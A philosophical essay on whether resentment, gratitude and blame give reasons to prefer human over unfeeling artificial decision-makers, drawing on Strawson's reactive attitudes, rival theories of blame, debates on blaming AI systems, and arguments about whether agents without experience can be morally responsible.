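# Resentment, gratitude and blame as reasons to prefer human decision-makers over artificial ones

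## The question, and the feelings in holding people responsible

People hold one another responsible by blaming, thanking, apologising, forgiving and punishing. Philosophers call these activities responsibility practices, and feelings are involved throughout. A family resents the surgeon who was careless with their father and is grateful to the nurse who stayed past the end of her shift, and the surgeon, ideally, feels guilty. Moral philosophers have long asked how far the practices depend on these feelings. The question has become practical as people hand over to artificial systems some decisions that doctors, judges and officials used to make, since such a system might decide well without feeling anything.

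Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, starts from two human doctors who are equal in every medically relevant way. Doctors make moral decisions as part of the job, such as how hard to press a frightened patient towards an operation, and if both are good at it there seems to be no reason to prefer one to the other. Semler then replaces one of them with an artificial system that responds to the same moral considerations and reaches the same decisions equally well, but has no experiences. Semler rejects Indifference, the principle that it never matters which of the two decides. Semler claims that some decisions call for more than the ability to decide morally, which could justify preferring the human even if the human is no better at deciding. Without such a reason, the preference can look like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

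The phrase "equally well" is meant to exclude the differences in accuracy, speed, cost and bias between real doctors and real systems. Any reason the comparison gives for preferring the human is therefore a *pro tanto* reason, one that other considerations can outweigh.

### The terms

A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons, and so can do right or wrong. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, because it matters for its own sake. A babysitter who goes out for the evening and leaves a baby alone wrongs the baby, but the baby doesn't wrong the neighbours by keeping them awake with its screaming. The baby is therefore a patient but not an agent. The babysitter is both, as nearly all adults are, so people seldom need to distinguish the two ideas. Semler's artificial doctor would be unfamiliar because it would be an agent that nobody can wrong.

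*Being responsible* is a fact about the one who acted, while *holding responsible* is what other people do about it. A driver who scrapes a parked car at night and is never traced is responsible, although nobody holds them responsible. People can also hold someone responsible who isn't, as when they blame the wrong child for a broken window.

"Consciousness" covers several things, and two of them matter here. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience: there is something it is like to have a toothache. *Access consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block's term, is the availability of information for reasoning, planning and the control of action. Someone with a toothache has the information that the tooth is bad, and uses it to ring the dentist and chew on the other side. In ordinary life the ache and the information arrive together. Philosophers separate them by imagining a *zombie*, a being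 that functions exactly as a human does and feels nothing. The zombie with a bad tooth winces, rings the dentist and chews on the other side, and nothing hurts. (Whether such a being is really possible is a matter of long dispute.)

A *functional attitude* is a state that affects thought and behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anyone feels it. For example, a man who snapped at a colleague in the morning keeps thinking about it, apologises at lunch, and watches his tone for the rest of the week. Whatever produces that pattern is functional guilt. He probably feels a pang as well, but the definition doesn't require one.

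According to Semler, artificial agents have at most functional or behavioural equivalents of emotions. A zombie has all the functional attitudes by definition, but an artificial doctor might have only a few of them, or none. If it has none, nothing makes it reconsider the mistake or try to make amends, and a preference for the human doctor might rest entirely on that missing function rather than on experience. The comparison isolates the importance of feeling only if the two doctors are functionally alike.

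It is also not obvious that a being without feelings cannot be wronged. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, say they are of two minds about this. On a common view, a being has a claim to decent treatment because it can have experiences that are good or bad in themselves, especially suffering. One of them has defended a rival view, on which a serious interest in going on living depends on access consciousness, because a being needs information available to its thinking to make plans or care how its life goes. On that view, an artificial agent with plans of its own might be a moral patient even if it had no felt experience.

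### Strawson's lecture

Most of the philosophy in this area goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a British Academy lecture about determinism, which is roughly the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens, including human choices. Strawson wanted to reconcile two parties. The optimists held that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. The pessimists replied that an offender has to deserve punishment, and that nobody deserves it unless determinism is false. Strawson thought the optimists had left out something vital, the familiar ways people respond to one another's attitudes, and that the pessimists had mistakenly looked to metaphysics to fill the gap.

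Strawson gives the example of someone treading on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help or did it out of contempt, but the victim will resent the contempt as he would not resent the slip. Gratitude works the same way. A person has reason to be grateful for a benefit if someone gave it out of goodwill, but not if it was a by-product of an unrelated scheme. The difference lies in the *quality of will*, which is the regard, disregard or malice that an action shows towards others. A deliberate snub may do no injury apart from the disregard or malice it shows.

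Strawson called these responses *reactive attitudes*. Resentment and gratitude are responses to what others do to me. Indignation is like resentment, but on behalf of somebody else (a person can be indignant on his own account too, but it has to be the sort of response he could have on a stranger's behalf). Guilt, remorse, shame and the sense of obligation belong to the person of whom others make the demand. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* covers all of these by describing a reactive attitude as x's reaction to what x takes to be the quality of y's will towards z. The attitude is resentment or gratitude when x and z are the same person, indignation or moral admiration when all three are different, and guilt when x and y are the same.

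Strawson thought all of these attitudes rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, which people make on their own behalf, on behalf of others, and of themselves. He doubted that a person could have one kind of attitude without the others. He found it barely conceivable that a man could resent every slight to himself but never feel indignant for anyone else, and called such a man a kind of moral solipsist. He thought someone with one kind of attitude fully developed and no trace of the others would be either a moral idiot or a saint.

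Some pleas, such as "he was pushed", "he didn't know" and "they left him no alternative", remove resentment without changing anybody's view of the person. Others still expect goodwill from him as an ordinary adult, and the plea shows only that this injury was not a sign that he lacked it. Later writers call such pleas *excuses*. Alvarez (2021), in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’*, points out that some of them do more than excuse: if he shoved me on purpose to get me out of the traffic, there was no wrong to excuse, and my resentment may turn into gratitude. The plea "he's only a small child" does change how others see the person, because it shows that they cannot make the ordinary demand for goodwill of him, or not yet. This is an *exemption*, and Strawson's other examples are severe mental illness and compulsion.

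An exemption brings a change of stance. In the *participant* stance, people deal with each other as parties to a relationship, open to resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and quarrels. In the *objective* stance, they treat a person as something to manage, cure, train or avoid. The objective stance can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson remarks that one can fight such a person but not quarrel with him. People also take the objective stance towards normal adults, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strains of involvement, though Strawson thought nobody could keep it up for long. Parents of young children shift between the two stances for years, practising with the child a kind of relationship it cannot fully enter yet.

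One of Strawson's exemptions is relevant to the artificial doctor. He places outside ordinary moral relations anyone wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes, such as guilt, because they lack a moral sense. Taking part in those relations therefore requires a capacity for guilt, although Strawson says very little about guilt itself, an oddity that *One Reactive Attitude to Rule Them All* takes as its starting point. An agent without experience is exempt if guilt has to be felt, however well it decides, but may not be if functional guilt is enough.

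### What Strawson says about feeling

Strawson constantly writes as though feeling were part of holding people responsible. He groups "attitudes and feelings" together, describes a man whose hand is trodden on as *feeling* resentment, and complains that philosophers forget what it is like to be involved with other people. Alvarez takes this language literally and reads the reactive attitudes as emotional reactions that people experience with varying intensity, and that depend on what they believe about the other person's intentions, capacities and circumstances.

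Chislenko notes in *Blame as Attention* that Strawson identified neither blame nor the reactive attitudes with emotions, although many of the philosophers he influenced now think of blame as an emotion. Some of the attitudes on Strawson's own list are hard to classify as emotions. He says that to forgive is to accept that the offender has repudiated the attitude behind the offence, and to forswear resentment, which sounds at least as much like an action as a feeling. Beglin, in *Two Strawsonian Strategies for Accounting for Morally Responsible Agency*, doubts that forgiveness, mutual love or the sense of obligation are emotions in the way that fear is. Followers who wanted a tidy theory have mostly shortened the list; R. Jay Wallace kept only resentment, indignation and guilt. When Jonathan Bennett tried to organise the attitudes more tightly, Strawson replied that it did not seem to him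 to matter if they had no strict definition.

The best evidence for a less emotional reading comes late in the lecture, where Strawson discusses people's readiness, including the offender's, to go along with punishment. He denies that "indignant boilings or remorseful pangs" always or even commonly accompany that readiness. But this remark concerns only the readiness to accept punishment, which he puts on a continuum with attitudes and feelings. A judge may pass sentence calmly and still be someone who gets indignant on other days. The remark therefore counts against the idea that every act of holding someone responsible must be accompanied by such a feeling, but it leaves open whether a creature that had never had these feelings could hold anyone responsible.

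His claim that to make the demand for goodwill just *is* to be prone to these attitudes has a similar gap, because the proneness could be to feelings or to behaviour. A zombie is not prone to feel anything, but it is fully prone to withdraw goodwill from offenders, protest, accept apologies and so on. Gary Watson, a sympathetic critic whom Alvarez quotes, would avoid this problem by denying that the demand has to go with any particular range of emotional responses. Watson had earlier pointed to Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people who held oppressors responsible without vindictiveness or malice. Their examples show that people can blame without hostility, but hardly that they can blame without feeling, since neither man was indifferent to what he opposed.

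Strawson was describing human beings, in whom the feeling and the function occur together, and his argument with the optimists and pessimists did not require him to separate them. Reading either answer into the lecture is probably a mistake.

A later exchange also suggests some caution about using Strawson's exemptions as a checklist. Strawson had argued that determinism could not undermine the reactive attitudes, because its truth would not make everybody ignorant, deluded or childish. The philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected that determinism might make the attitudes inappropriate without making anyone fit an exemption on that list. Strawson conceded in 1995 that his argument was either invalid or assumed what it was meant to prove, as De Mesel (2022) recounts in *Taking the Straight Path*. Strawson does not list a lack of experience among the exemptions either, but this is no evidence that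 a being without experience would not be exempt. All the people he exempts are human, so he had no occasion to consider such a being.

### To be responsible is to be a fitting target

Many readers of Strawson's lecture have found in it a theory of responsibility, on which to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of the reactive attitudes. In Wallace's version, someone is morally responsible if and only if it would be appropriate to hold them so. This leaves open whether people are responsible because it is appropriate to hold them responsible, or the other way round. David Shoemaker goes further and holds that an agent is responsible *because* a reactive attitude towards the agent would be fitting. Philosophers call this a response-dependent theory, since it makes a fact about the agent depend on how it is fitting for others to respond.

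People sometimes hold the wrong person responsible, and this does not make that person responsible. The word "appropriate" is there to deal with such cases. But if a community's own practice is the only standard of what is appropriate, Alvarez explains, then a whole community could never be mistaken about a whole class of beings. This matters for artificial agents, because it would be strange to conclude that software had become responsible just because everyone had begun to resent it. *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* (Smith and Vickers 2021) applies Strawson's account to machines but rejects the purely response-dependent reading because of a human example. Someone whose severe developmental disability is not visible does me harm, and I resent it. When I learn of the disability, I conclude that my resentment was understandable given what I could observe, but misplaced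 all along.

Alvarez doubts that the slogan was ever Strawson's. On her reading, facts about the other person's capacities and circumstances make resentment appropriate, and those facts hold whether or not anybody resents anything. De Mesel finds further evidence in Strawson's later reply to Prasad, where Strawson listed what it takes to act responsibly: the person was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the means and the opportunity to do otherwise, and ideally knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral ones. The list does not include other people's reactive attitudes. According to De Mesel, Strawson used the list to describe how the concept of responsibility operates, and appealed to the reactive attitudes to explain that we have the concept because we care about the quality of will with which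 people treat us.

This seems the better reading of Strawson. If it is right, whether people do or would resent the artificial doctor is irrelevant. The doctor might well meet most of the conditions on the list, since knowledge, alternatives and choice do not obviously require experience. But according to De Mesel, those conditions matter because they bear on whether an action can show good will, ill will or indifference. The hard question is therefore whether a being that feels nothing can wish a patient well or hold her in contempt, and the list does not help answer it.

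### Three questions

The first question is whether blaming someone requires feeling anything. Suppose an artificial system reviews a surgeon's record and issues a reprimand that is accurate and deserved. Whether the system has blamed the surgeon or only reported a finding depends on what blame is. Philosophers have variously described it as a judgment, an emotion or a kind of action.

A separate question is whether the target of blame must be able to feel. Here the system made the decision, the patient died, and the family wants to hold the system responsible. McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, thinks resentment is appropriate only toward agents who can understand the demand it expresses and who care, or can come to care, about meeting it. "Care" might mean a feeling or a functional attitude, and whether an artificial agent qualifies depends on which is meant. Shepherd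 and Levy observe that writers on responsibility have often assumed, without arguing for it, that access consciousness is the kind that matters for responsibility. If that assumption is right, an agent without feelings could still qualify.

The answers to the other two questions don't settle who should decide. Someone could believe that only feeling beings can blame or deserve blame, and still want an artificial doctor in the operating theatre because survival is what matters there. Conversely, Semler argues in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without consciousness, so an agent without feelings could be a genuine moral agent. Yet Semler would still keep some decisions in human hands. The answer also depends on the job. Whether blame has to be felt bears directly on jurors, because their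 job is to judge someone. A doctor is mostly the one whom patients thank, blame or forgive, so a reason to prefer her to an artificial doctor would have to come from something she can do with their thanks or blame that it cannot.

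## Whether blame has to be felt

People can know whose fault something was and still not blame anybody. A man whose table top has warped may say that it was certainly the carpenter's fault, but that he forgave her long ago. Menges, in *The Emotion Account of Blame*, uses a case like this to show that blaming takes more than a judgment of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) adds the case of an accomplice who sees that his partner's crime was wrong but only admires its skill. Gary Watson objected that if blame were only judgment, people who blame would be "moral clerks" who record faults from a distance.

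Most philosophers of blame therefore think that blaming someone requires more than judging that they did wrong, but they disagree about what else it requires. If it requires a feeling, then an artificial system that feels nothing can accurately reprimand a careless surgeon but cannot blame her.

### What turns a judgment into blame

Wallace (1994) thought that I can hold someone responsible just by judging that resentment would be appropriate, but that I blame them only if I actually feel resentment. Susan Wolf and Menges treat anger as central to blame, and Menges treats guilt as the form self-blame takes.

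The best evidence for this view is that people can still blame someone after learning that nobody was at fault. In one of Menges's examples, Alice has promised Barbara to bring home bread, but a car crash blocks the only road to the bakery. Barbara sees Alice stuck in the traffic and understands that she isn't at fault, but later, at home, finds that she blames Alice anyway. Fear can persist in the same way, as when people go on fearing dogs they know are harmless, whereas someone who notices that two of her judgments conflict usually gives one up.

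Pamela Hieronymi objects that blame stings, and that being the target of somebody's unpleasant emotional disturbance can't explain why. She attributes the sting to the judgment that one has shown ill will. Menges answers that anger is more than a disturbance, because it presents the other person as having attacked something one values and brings a tendency to punish. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the content of anger and what anger makes people do, and a functional attitude could have the same content and effects without being felt.

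George Sher thinks that to blame someone is to believe that they acted badly and to wish that they hadn't, where the wish comes from a general commitment to morality. This belief and wish normally dispose people to anger and reproach, but on Sher's view someone can blame without getting angry. However, people can have both the belief and the wish without blaming. Angela Smith describes a mother who believes that her son has committed a crime and wishes he hadn't, but doesn't blame him. People can also blame without the wish. Fricker (2025), in *Minimalist Blame*, imagines a spouse who spends money the couple cannot afford on a thousand lottery tickets, idiotically sure of winning, and then wins. The other spouse still blames them for the idiocy, but hardly wishes it hadn't happened.

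On T. M. Scanlon's account (2008), to blame someone is to judge that they have damaged a relationship and to revise one's own attitudes to fit. In his example, his friend Joe makes cruel jokes about him at a party. Blaming Joe means confiding in him less, trusting him less, and perhaps no longer hoping that things go well for him. Wallace replied that this "leaves the blame out of blame", because it contains no opprobrium, the condemnation that people dread when others blame them. Smith's related worry was that a mother who shows her guilty son extra love has also changed the relationship because of what he did, but nobody would call that blaming him. She proposes that a change of attitude is blame when it is a form of *protest*, which doesn't require any particular emotion.

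Fricker also doubts that blame is a form of protest. A person can blame someone privately, but a friend who skips a march and promises to protest inwardly at home is not protesting. People also protest against deeds, whereas they blame agents. Someone who blames a host for a cruel joke may well be protesting against the joke at the same time, just as someone who flicks a switch may also scare off a burglar.

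Other philosophers define blame by its function. For David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, that function is to signal the blamer's commitment to certain norms. In an earlier paper, *What's the Point of Blame* (2016), Fricker held that the central kind of blame is communicated to the wrongdoer, and that its point is to bring the two people's moral understandings into line. On a functional account, resentment, a rebuke and a cold shoulder can all be blame if they serve the relevant function. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, object that blame might not actually serve its supposed function. Some research suggests that blaming children is a poor way to teach them norms. If that is true of blame generally, then a purely functional definition implies that people have never blamed anyone, which is absurd.

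In *Working out how blame works*, Jefferson (2026) separates three projects that are easy to confuse: explaining why people blame, defining what counts as blame, and justifying the practice. Jefferson finds no functional explanation well developed yet, because supporters seldom make clear whether they mean by function what blamers are trying to achieve, an effect that natural selection favoured, or a contribution to some larger social system. Victoria McGeer comes closest, suggesting that anger evolved as a signal. Someone who gets angry when a norm is broken, to her own disadvantage, shows would-be offenders that she means to enforce it. This may well explain why human blame is so often angry, but it doesn't follow that calm blame isn't blame, or that a creature with a different history would need anger to blame.

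Two recent accounts try to keep the edge of blame without tying it to anger. Brink and Nelkin say that blame has a core, which is the belief that someone is blameworthy together with an aversive attitude towards them. The attitude can be anything from mild disappointment to horror, and rebukes, protests and demands for an apology are its normal effects. (They also float a version in which the core is a single stance of holding something against a person, made up of many dispositions, in the way that loving baseball is.)

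Fricker now defines blame as a judgment of fault that a person makes from an "Active Accusatory Stance", meaning a readiness to do things like confront, question, avoid or complain about the culprit. In 2016 she assumed that an accusation needed feeling to get the wrongdoer's attention. She has dropped that requirement, and points out that judges and jurors couldn't do their work if they couldn't blame dispassionately.

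### Four cases

Suppose a woman decides that an old friend has let her down too often, and calmly unfriends him. Smith gives this as an example of blame, and Scanlon can agree. For Menges, it depends on whether she can still be angry with him. If she is still prone to anger, the unfriending is probably part of it and counts as blame. If she has lost the ability to be angry with him, Menges thinks her response is too peaceful to be blame, even though she judges him at fault and acts on that judgment. Menges admits that intuitions clash here, but argues that the aggressive side of blame explains why people dislike it and worry about whether it is fair. That seems only partly right, since a friend who cuts someone off without anger can hurt them more than one who shouts, and can be just as unfair.

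Blaming the dead causes difficulties for a different set of theories. Many people blame Nero for the burning of Rome, but few resent him. Wallace can say that they judge him blameworthy without blaming him. Brink and Nelkin have the more believable reply, that readers of history are seldom quite indifferent; even a fictional character like Mr Casaubon, the selfish husband in *Middlemarch*, provokes some dismay. Nero is no problem for Sher, because people can wish that he had acted better. Scanlon needs a relationship that blame can revise, and appeals to a rather thin one, the moral relationship among all rational beings. Jefferson points out in *Blaming the dead* that nobody can blame the dead if blame, by definition, involves communicating with wrongdoers or improving them. People who blame the dead can still send a signal to the living.

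A woman who has resented her brother for ten years over the sale of their parents' house feels nothing during dreamless sleep, but it would be odd to say that she has stopped blaming him. Menges distinguishes two meanings of "angry". An emotional *episode* lasts for minutes or hours and typically has a feel, such as the heat and tension of anger. An emotional *stance* can last for years. In her case, it is a tendency to have such episodes, to see her brother in a bad light, to take his untidy desk as further proof of his character, and to complain about him to friends. While asleep, she has the stance without an episode, so blame doesn't require a feeling at the time.

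This case is awkward for Smith, since a woman in a dreamless sleep isn't protesting against anything. It is also a little awkward for Fricker, who describes old accusations as going dormant and reviving. Her definition, read strictly, might imply that the sister stops blaming each night while she sleeps.

The sleeper is a poor model for a machine that blames without feeling. She would be furious if she woke up and thought about the house, and Menges makes that tendency to anger a necessary part of the stance. An unfeeling system might have the rest of the pattern, including the suspicion and the complaints, and still lack that tendency.

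Finally, a man reads in the newspaper that the treasurer of a distant golf club stole its funds. He is convinced that the treasurer did it and had no excuse, and he turns to the crossword. Hardly anyone in this debate would say that he blames the treasurer. He isn't angry, doesn't particularly wish the theft hadn't happened, doesn't change how he deals with the treasurer, and accuses nobody. His indifference is incompatible with the aversive attitude that Brink and Nelkin describe.

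The golf club story doesn't show that the reader fails to blame the thief because he feels nothing, since he also has no inclination to do anything about the theft. A dispassionate juror may feel as little as he does and still take the crime seriously. She listens for an excuse, and she would object if another juror dismissed the crime as unimportant. So the story shows that people cannot blame someone for a wrong they don't care about at all. None of the four cases shows whether something that never feels can care, because all four are about human beings who have feelings at other times.

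### A target that feels nothing

People say they blame the brakes for a crash. Brink and Nelkin treat this as a separate notion of blame, unconnected to holding anyone to account. Chislenko doubts that the word changes its meaning, since nobody hears a pun in "Don't blame me, blame the brakes!" On Chislenko's account, blame in general is attention to something as a source of badness. Fricker thinks people find fault with brakes but don't accuse them, except in play. An AI system that pursues goals is harder to classify than a set of brakes.

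Altehenger and Menges (2024) discuss such systems in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. They borrow the philosopher Christian List's thin definition of an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. They assume that many AI systems already fit this definition, but not that any of them is conscious. Toddlers and many animals also fit it, so fitting it doesn't settle whether an agent can be blameworthy.

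Without taking a side on what blame is, they ask what good it does and whether it would still do enough of that good if people aimed it at an AI system. If it would, they think people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame such systems.

Altehenger and Menges set retribution aside, partly because they reject the idea that harm to the guilty is ever good in itself. Even someone who accepts that idea would have difficulty applying it to artificial systems, because blame would have to harm the system by causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or making its life go worse. Altehenger and Menges think that present systems plausibly feel no pain. Such systems may well have desires, but there is no general reason to suppose that blame frustrates those desires, and it is far from clear what the systems' interests or quality of life would be.

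Changing behaviour looks more promising. A system could treat blame as feedback, either by passing complaints to a human supervisor who reprograms it or by learning from them directly. Altehenger and Menges think this has advantages over blaming people, who often accept a criticism and then lapse, or else retaliate against the critic, though this assumes that the system has learned the right lesson. The feedback doesn't have to be blame, however, since an engineer who marks an answer as wrong may change the system's behaviour without blaming anything.

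Blame also starts conversations in which the person blamed can explain, justify what they did or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, could fully take part, because they couldn't explain how they had reached their decisions. But people still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who cannot answer, and they do it to sharpen their own moral sense. They could discuss a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety for the same reason. However, a slaveholder could once have answered, and part of the complaint against him is that he should have known better, whereas the car may never have been able to answer or to know better.

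Blaming a machine can still serve as protest, for a similar reason. Pedestrians who object to the car stand up for their own safety in front of one another, whether or not the car understands. Blame can also still serve as a signal. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who blames it shows everyone in the room that he opposes the discrimination, and shows the customers it kept waiting that somebody is on their side. Altehenger and Menges expect this to become more important as machines take over more human work.

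Fricker's point about deeds and agents raises a problem here. If people are protesting against a deed, the pedestrians can protest against the car's driving without blaming the car, and the diner can condemn what the waiter did and blame the company that built the waiter. Altehenger and Menges make a good case that protest and solidarity are worth having when a machine does the harm, but it is less clear that either has to be directed at the machine.

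Altehenger and Menges take their remaining function from Scanlon. They imagine that an AI system replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, and draws up the staff plan. The system works well for a long time, then starts to prioritise searching the internet for bargains, and the household begins to quarrel. The users stop relying on it and order a new one, much as an employer might take the job away from Stevens if he were slovenly. Altehenger and Menges compare this with the way people withdraw their trust from a ferry company after a fatal accident, or spend less time with a pet that misbehaves. People also replace clocks that run slow. The staff planner really does differ from a clock in having priorities, but Wallace's complaint about the missing opprobrium seems even stronger here than in the case of Joe.

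The resulting reason is only *pro tanto* because blaming the machine can let the designer or the company escape blame, and then people may do better to blame only them. Altehenger and Menges reply that sometimes no human being is to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit is absent when the victim needs someone to speak up.

A machine isn't blameworthy just because blaming it is useful. In their view, blame is fully appropriate only if the target is morally responsible for what it did, and they leave open whether an AI system could be. But they claim that a common objection to blaming the innocent doesn't apply here. Blaming people who don't deserve it is unfair because it hurts them, and blame plausibly doesn't hurt a system that feels nothing. The blame might still be a mistake, just as it is a mistake to resent a slip as though it were contempt.

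### Blaming and being blamed without feeling

On the emotion account, an artificial system that reviews the surgeon's record can blame him only if it can be angry. Menges mentions a view, found in Martha Nussbaum's work, that an emotional episode doesn't have to include any feeling. On that view, an unfeeling system could be angry if it represents the surgeon's carelessness as an attack on something it values and tends to act accordingly. If anger has to be felt, such a system can't blame him. Producing angry words isn't enough on either view. Menges calls it merely seeming blame when a person makes an angry scene because she has lost a bet.

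It is much easier for an unfeeling agent to be blamed than to blame others, because only the one who blames has to feel anger. On this account, a family that is furious with an artificial doctor does blame it, whether or not their anger is fitting.

The answer also depends on how Brink and Nelkin's proposal is read. If the core of blame is an aversive emotion, the artificial reviewer probably cannot blame, but it might be able to hold something against the surgeon if that requires only the right belief and dispositions. Sher's belief and desire, and most of the changes on Scanlon's list, don't obviously require feeling. On Scanlon's account, a reviewer could blame the surgeon if it wanted surgeons to take care and stopped trusting him with difficult operations because he hadn't. It could also blame him on Sher's account if its desire came from a commitment to morality. Scanlon requires only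 that the other party to a relationship be able to make decisions and to conform to the relevant standards regularly and not by accident, which an artificial doctor could do. Smith's account doesn't require an emotion from either side, although the reviewer would need something to stand up for before its reprimand could be a protest.

The functional accounts may not be the most open to blamers without feelings, although they seem to be. Human blame is informative partly because it is quick and nearly automatic, which makes it hard to fake. A language model can write an indignant paragraph on either side of a case with almost no effort, so a bystander can learn very little from its indignation about what it will enforce. If the point of blame is to signal commitments, the artificial reviewer's reprimand would be a poor signal until people had other evidence of the reviewer's commitments, such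 as a long record of treating careless surgeons consistently. This is a problem of trust, and feeling would help only if people could tell that the reviewer had it.

Fricker's account gives the most uneven result. Her example of a dispassionate juror suggests that the artificial reviewer could blame, provided that it can accuse. But she doesn't define accusation independently; she relies on her readers knowing what it is like to be accused. She also says that a blunt knife or a slow laptop can't properly be accused, both because it doesn't act and because it couldn't feel the accusation's force. An artificial doctor acts but couldn't feel that force. If only acting matters, people can properly accuse it. If feeling the force matters as well, an unfeeling agent could blame others for their mistakes although nobody could properly blame it for its own.

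## Whether an agent without feelings can be responsible at all

If an agent without feelings cannot be responsible for anything, an artificial doctor is a sophisticated instrument. A patient could then prefer a human doctor because somebody ought to answer for decisions about her life, without appealing to resentment or gratitude. That argument fails if an unfeeling agent can be responsible. As Semler points out, opponents of robot judges could then no longer object only that a robot isn't a moral agent. They would have to explain why sentencing calls for a moral agent that is also conscious.

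### Levy's zombies

Neil Levy, in a 2014 book on consciousness and responsibility, argues that responsibility doesn't require felt experience. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Zombies have no felt experience.
2. Zombies can do everything that people can do.
3. People can do whatever it takes to be morally responsible, such as weighing reasons and controlling their impulses.
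4. So zombies can do whatever it takes to be morally responsible (from 2 and 3).
5. So moral responsibility doesn't require felt experience (from 1 and 4).

The argument doesn't depend on any particular list of conditions for responsibility, because zombies can supposedly do anything on the list that people can do. Step 3 assumes that people are sometimes responsible. Levy doubts this, for reasons to do with luck, but the argument is only about what responsibility would consist in.

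On Levy's view, responsibility requires access consciousness, meaning that information is available throughout the mind. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, explain that a decision can then draw on more of a person's beliefs and values, so the person controls the action better and it shows more of what they stand for. They don't think responsibility always requires access consciousness, since people blame a friend who forgot a birthday. But they agree with Levy that felt experience is "arguably irrelevant". For example, someone who bumps into a stranger may offer the excuse "I didn't see you there", but it would be a strange excuse to say that he saw the stranger and the seeing had no particular feel.

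This point is about excuses, however, and the dispute about zombies is about exemptions. Madva distinguishes being a candidate for responsibility at all from being responsible for a particular act. Madva can accept that a man is to blame for parking across his neighbour's drive even if he feels little as he does it, while thinking that feelings do matter to some acts, such as an apology. The claim is that the man must be capable of feeling to be a candidate for blame at all. Ordinary excuses can't test that claim, because everybody who makes one can feel.

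Madva's main objection is that step 2 begs the question. Many of Strawson's followers think that responsibility depends on being able to feel resentment, gratitude and guilt, and on caring how other people feel. If they are right, people can do something that zombies can't, and that ability is what is in dispute. Madva finds it absurd to praise something wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it can't feel anything in response, and doubts that such a thing could deserve the praise.

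Madva imagines a person called Vera to show that experience can matter even when function stays the same. Vera behaves exactly like other people, but her moral feelings are reversed. Blame gives her the warm glow that others get from praise, and praise stings. Madva's intuition is that Vera is less responsible than most people, so we should resent her less when she behaves badly and admire her more when she behaves well.

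The case is less persuasive than it looks. Vera responds to blame as other people do, by avoiding it, apologising and mending her ways. The glow she gets from being blamed never tempts her to misbehave, since if it did she would no longer function like everyone else. She therefore has no struggle against temptation that we should make allowances for, though it is natural to imagine one. She suffers whenever anybody thanks her and deserves sympathy for that, but it hardly makes her less to blame for telling a lie. Madva concedes that Vera may be difficult to conceive of at all, because people generally seek what feels good and avoid what feels bad.

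Madva also concedes that the Strawsonian side relies on intuition as much as Levy does. Levy reasons that experience can't matter because it makes no difference to what anyone can do, while the Strawsonian reasons that it must make a difference because it obviously matters. Surveys suggest that most people share the Strawsonian intuition. Neither argument gives the other side much reason to change its view, so it is more useful to ask what an agent without experience would be unable to do or understand.

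### Whether a moral agent has to know what pain is like

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must understand what it means to hurt someone, which takes experience of pain. If a zombie standing on a woman's foot moves when she says that it hurts, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Likewise, a robot that carries someone's shopping is only following an instruction. The ache in the person's arms is not a reason for the robot, because nothing matters to it. Its "values" are at most items on a list with a number beside each. On Véliz's view, a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

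Véliz thinks agents need some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. People imagine what an action would do to others, flinch or smile at the thought, and this reaction moves them to act one way or the other.

Some of Véliz's other examples are about inflexible machines rather than unfeeling ones. An algorithm that finds vulnerable people and shows them advertisements for nearly worthless degrees can't wonder whether it ought to, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist. Most software was like this in 2021, but language models now refuse some requests and give moral reasons for doing so. Véliz also worries that designers will escape blame, but that doesn't show that no algorithm could be a moral agent. The argument from pain is more important because it applies to a perfect zombie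 as much as to a simple program.

Semler takes the opposite view and defends it by examining four capacities that moral agency requires. One is action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and Semler argues that none of these states has to be felt. A woman may take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Someone can likewise want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling the desire. Some theories do tie desire to feeling by defining it in terms of pleasure, but if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, then the pleasure is an effect and can't be the desire itself.

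Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. People also apply the concept of pain to others, and an agent without feelings could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares such an agent to a blind person with a device for identifying colours, who would miss the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that the blind person could learn that blue makes people calm, and even why, and that it would be far too strict to say she had no concept of red.

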